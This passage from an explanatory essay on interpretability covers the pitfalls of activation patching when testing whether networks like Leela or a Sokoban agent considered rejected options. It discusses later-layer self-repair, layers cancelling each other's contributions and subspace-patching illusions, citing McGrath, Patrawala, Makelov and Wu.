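If $w \cdot g$ is zero, the subtraction changes nothing. If the activations contain a trace of the upward route, the subtraction erases it. The researcher could then block the left-hand route and count the ticks until the agent settles on the upward one. A longer delay than in a run without the subtraction would suggest that the agent had been using the trace, although the subtraction may also remove other information that lies along the same direction.

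### When later layers undo the patch

A patch can also fail to change the output even though the network uses the activations. Cruz found a possible case in Leela, where probes predicted the opponent's replies with high accuracy, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect on the chosen move in any type of puzzle. The network may not use this information, or its use may be spread over several components, so that changing one square has little effect.

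The evidence of such compensation is clearer in language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). They measured how much each layer contributed to the logit of the model's top answer. Then they replaced the layer's output with its output from other prompts and measured how far that logit fell.

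For most prompts and layers, disabling a layer lowered the top answer's logit by less than the layer's own contribution. This was unexpected, since removing a layer may also disrupt later ones. When the researchers disabled one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and other late layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a contribution of 1 would lower the final logit by only about 0.3. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing this behaviour.

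Leela and the Sokoban agent may not repair themselves to the same extent. But if a patch damages one copy of the information about B and a second copy takes over, the odds will barely change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the agent never evaluated B.

Rejection itself could have the same effect. McGrath and colleagues describe a simple circuit in which a later component cancels the output of an earlier one. Suppose an early layer adds 2 to the score of a queen sacrifice, and a later layer detects the flaw and subtracts 2. If a patch removes the early contribution, the later layer subtracts nothing. The net contribution is zero with or without the patch, so patching the early layer doesn't change the output, even though that layer did raise the sacrifice's score.

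Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found something similar in language models running normally, as reported in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. Each layer of a transformer adds a vector to a running total. They compared the directions of these vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of the seven model families they studied, the vectors from neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before. Layers further apart did not show this pattern. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match.

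Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as layers adding candidate features and the next layers removing the inappropriate ones. They did not study choices between actions, so the features may not correspond to options. But if agents' networks work similarly, a rejected option might be visible at only one layer, and patching it there might have little effect on the output.

A researcher can expose this kind of compensation by holding the later layers at their original values during the patch. In the sacrifice example, the early contribution falls from 2 to 0 while the later layer still subtracts 2, so the final contribution falls from 0 to −2, which reveals the hidden effect. In Leela, freezing every later layer would also block the effect of patching information about B's third move, because that information can reach the output only through later layers. The researcher would have to leave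 the path from the third-move square to the first-move square unfrozen and hold the rest fixed.

### When a patch creates its own effect

The opposite error can arise when a researcher patches only part of an activation vector. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output through a pathway the network does not normally use.

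A chess network's activations might include a number that is 1 when a queen trade is good and 0 when it is bad, but that no later layer uses. Raising a second number would make the trade more likely, but that number is 0 both in a position where the trade is good and in one where it is bad. The network therefore uses neither number to decide whether to trade queens.

Now suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activations are $(1,0)$ in the position where the trade is good and $(0,0)$ where it is bad. Their projections onto $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and 0. Copying the projection from the first position into the second gives

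$$(0,0) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

The patch raises the second number from 0 to 0.5, which makes the trade more likely, whereas copying both numbers in full would give $(1,0)$ and leave the output unchanged. This happens because the patch combines a number that varies with the trade but has no effect on the output with one that could affect the output but does not vary. As a result, the direction seems to encode the quality of the trade, and the network seems to act on it.

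Makelov and colleagues found real examples in language models. In one task, the model had to work out which of two people in a sentence would receive something. A search for directions that changed the answer found one in a layer that, according to earlier work, contributed almost nothing to the task. They expect this problem to be common when a search selects directions for their effect on the output. They also show a case where the same method found a direction the model did use, which they confirmed with further experiments on the mechanism.

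Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They warn that a method for detecting illusions might therefore reject good explanations. They attribute the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but accept that the examples were useful to the field.

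This disagreement matters especially for rejected options. A large effect from patching part of a layer, with almost none from patching the whole layer, can suggest an illusion, but a candidate that the network proposed and then cancelled could produce the same result. One part of the activations would favour the queen sacrifice and another would count against it, so their effects would cancel when a researcher patches both. Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely that such balanced pairs exist in every layer where their method finds an effect. However, a researcher studying a particular move that the network may have rejected is looking for such a pair. Distinguishing a rejected candidate from an illusion requires evidence that both parts vary in ordinary positions, because the misleading pathway in the example stays at zero until someone patches it.

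Cruz's chess experiments avoid this problem because he replaced all 768 activations on a square. But the patch also replaces everything else the network stores there, such as which piece currently occupies the square.

### What the researcher still has to supply

Patching needs no training labels, but someone must still name the alternative and say where the network stores it. In Cruz's study, one line came from the puzzle's solution and the other from Leela's probabilities for the first move and for the positions that followed. The locations were known because each square has its own activations in the network. Bush and colleagues designed the longer routes themselves and relied on a similar match between the board and the agent's memory. Their steering vectors came from probes trained only on what the agent did, but such vectors can still write a rejected route into the network because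 the agent follows a similar route in some other level.

For immediate moves in chess, a researcher could run the test without naming an alternative. Patching each of the 64 squares at each of Leela's 15 layers takes 960 runs per altered board, and each run gives a new logit for every legal move. But the altered board determines which moves get better or worse, so choosing it narrows the alternatives being tested. Longer lines are harder to test this way because, with about 30 legal moves at each turn, there are roughly 27,000 sequences of three moves, and many of them share squares. If patching c4 has an effect, a researcher can't tell from that alone which sequence the effect belongs to.

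In many networks, places on a board also don't map conveniently to places in the activations. A language model might represent a rejected answer in any direction at any token, so the researcher has to search for the direction. Choosing the one with the largest effect on the output risks the error that Makelov and colleagues described. The researcher could instead train a probe to find the direction, but that requires examples labelled with the rejected answer.
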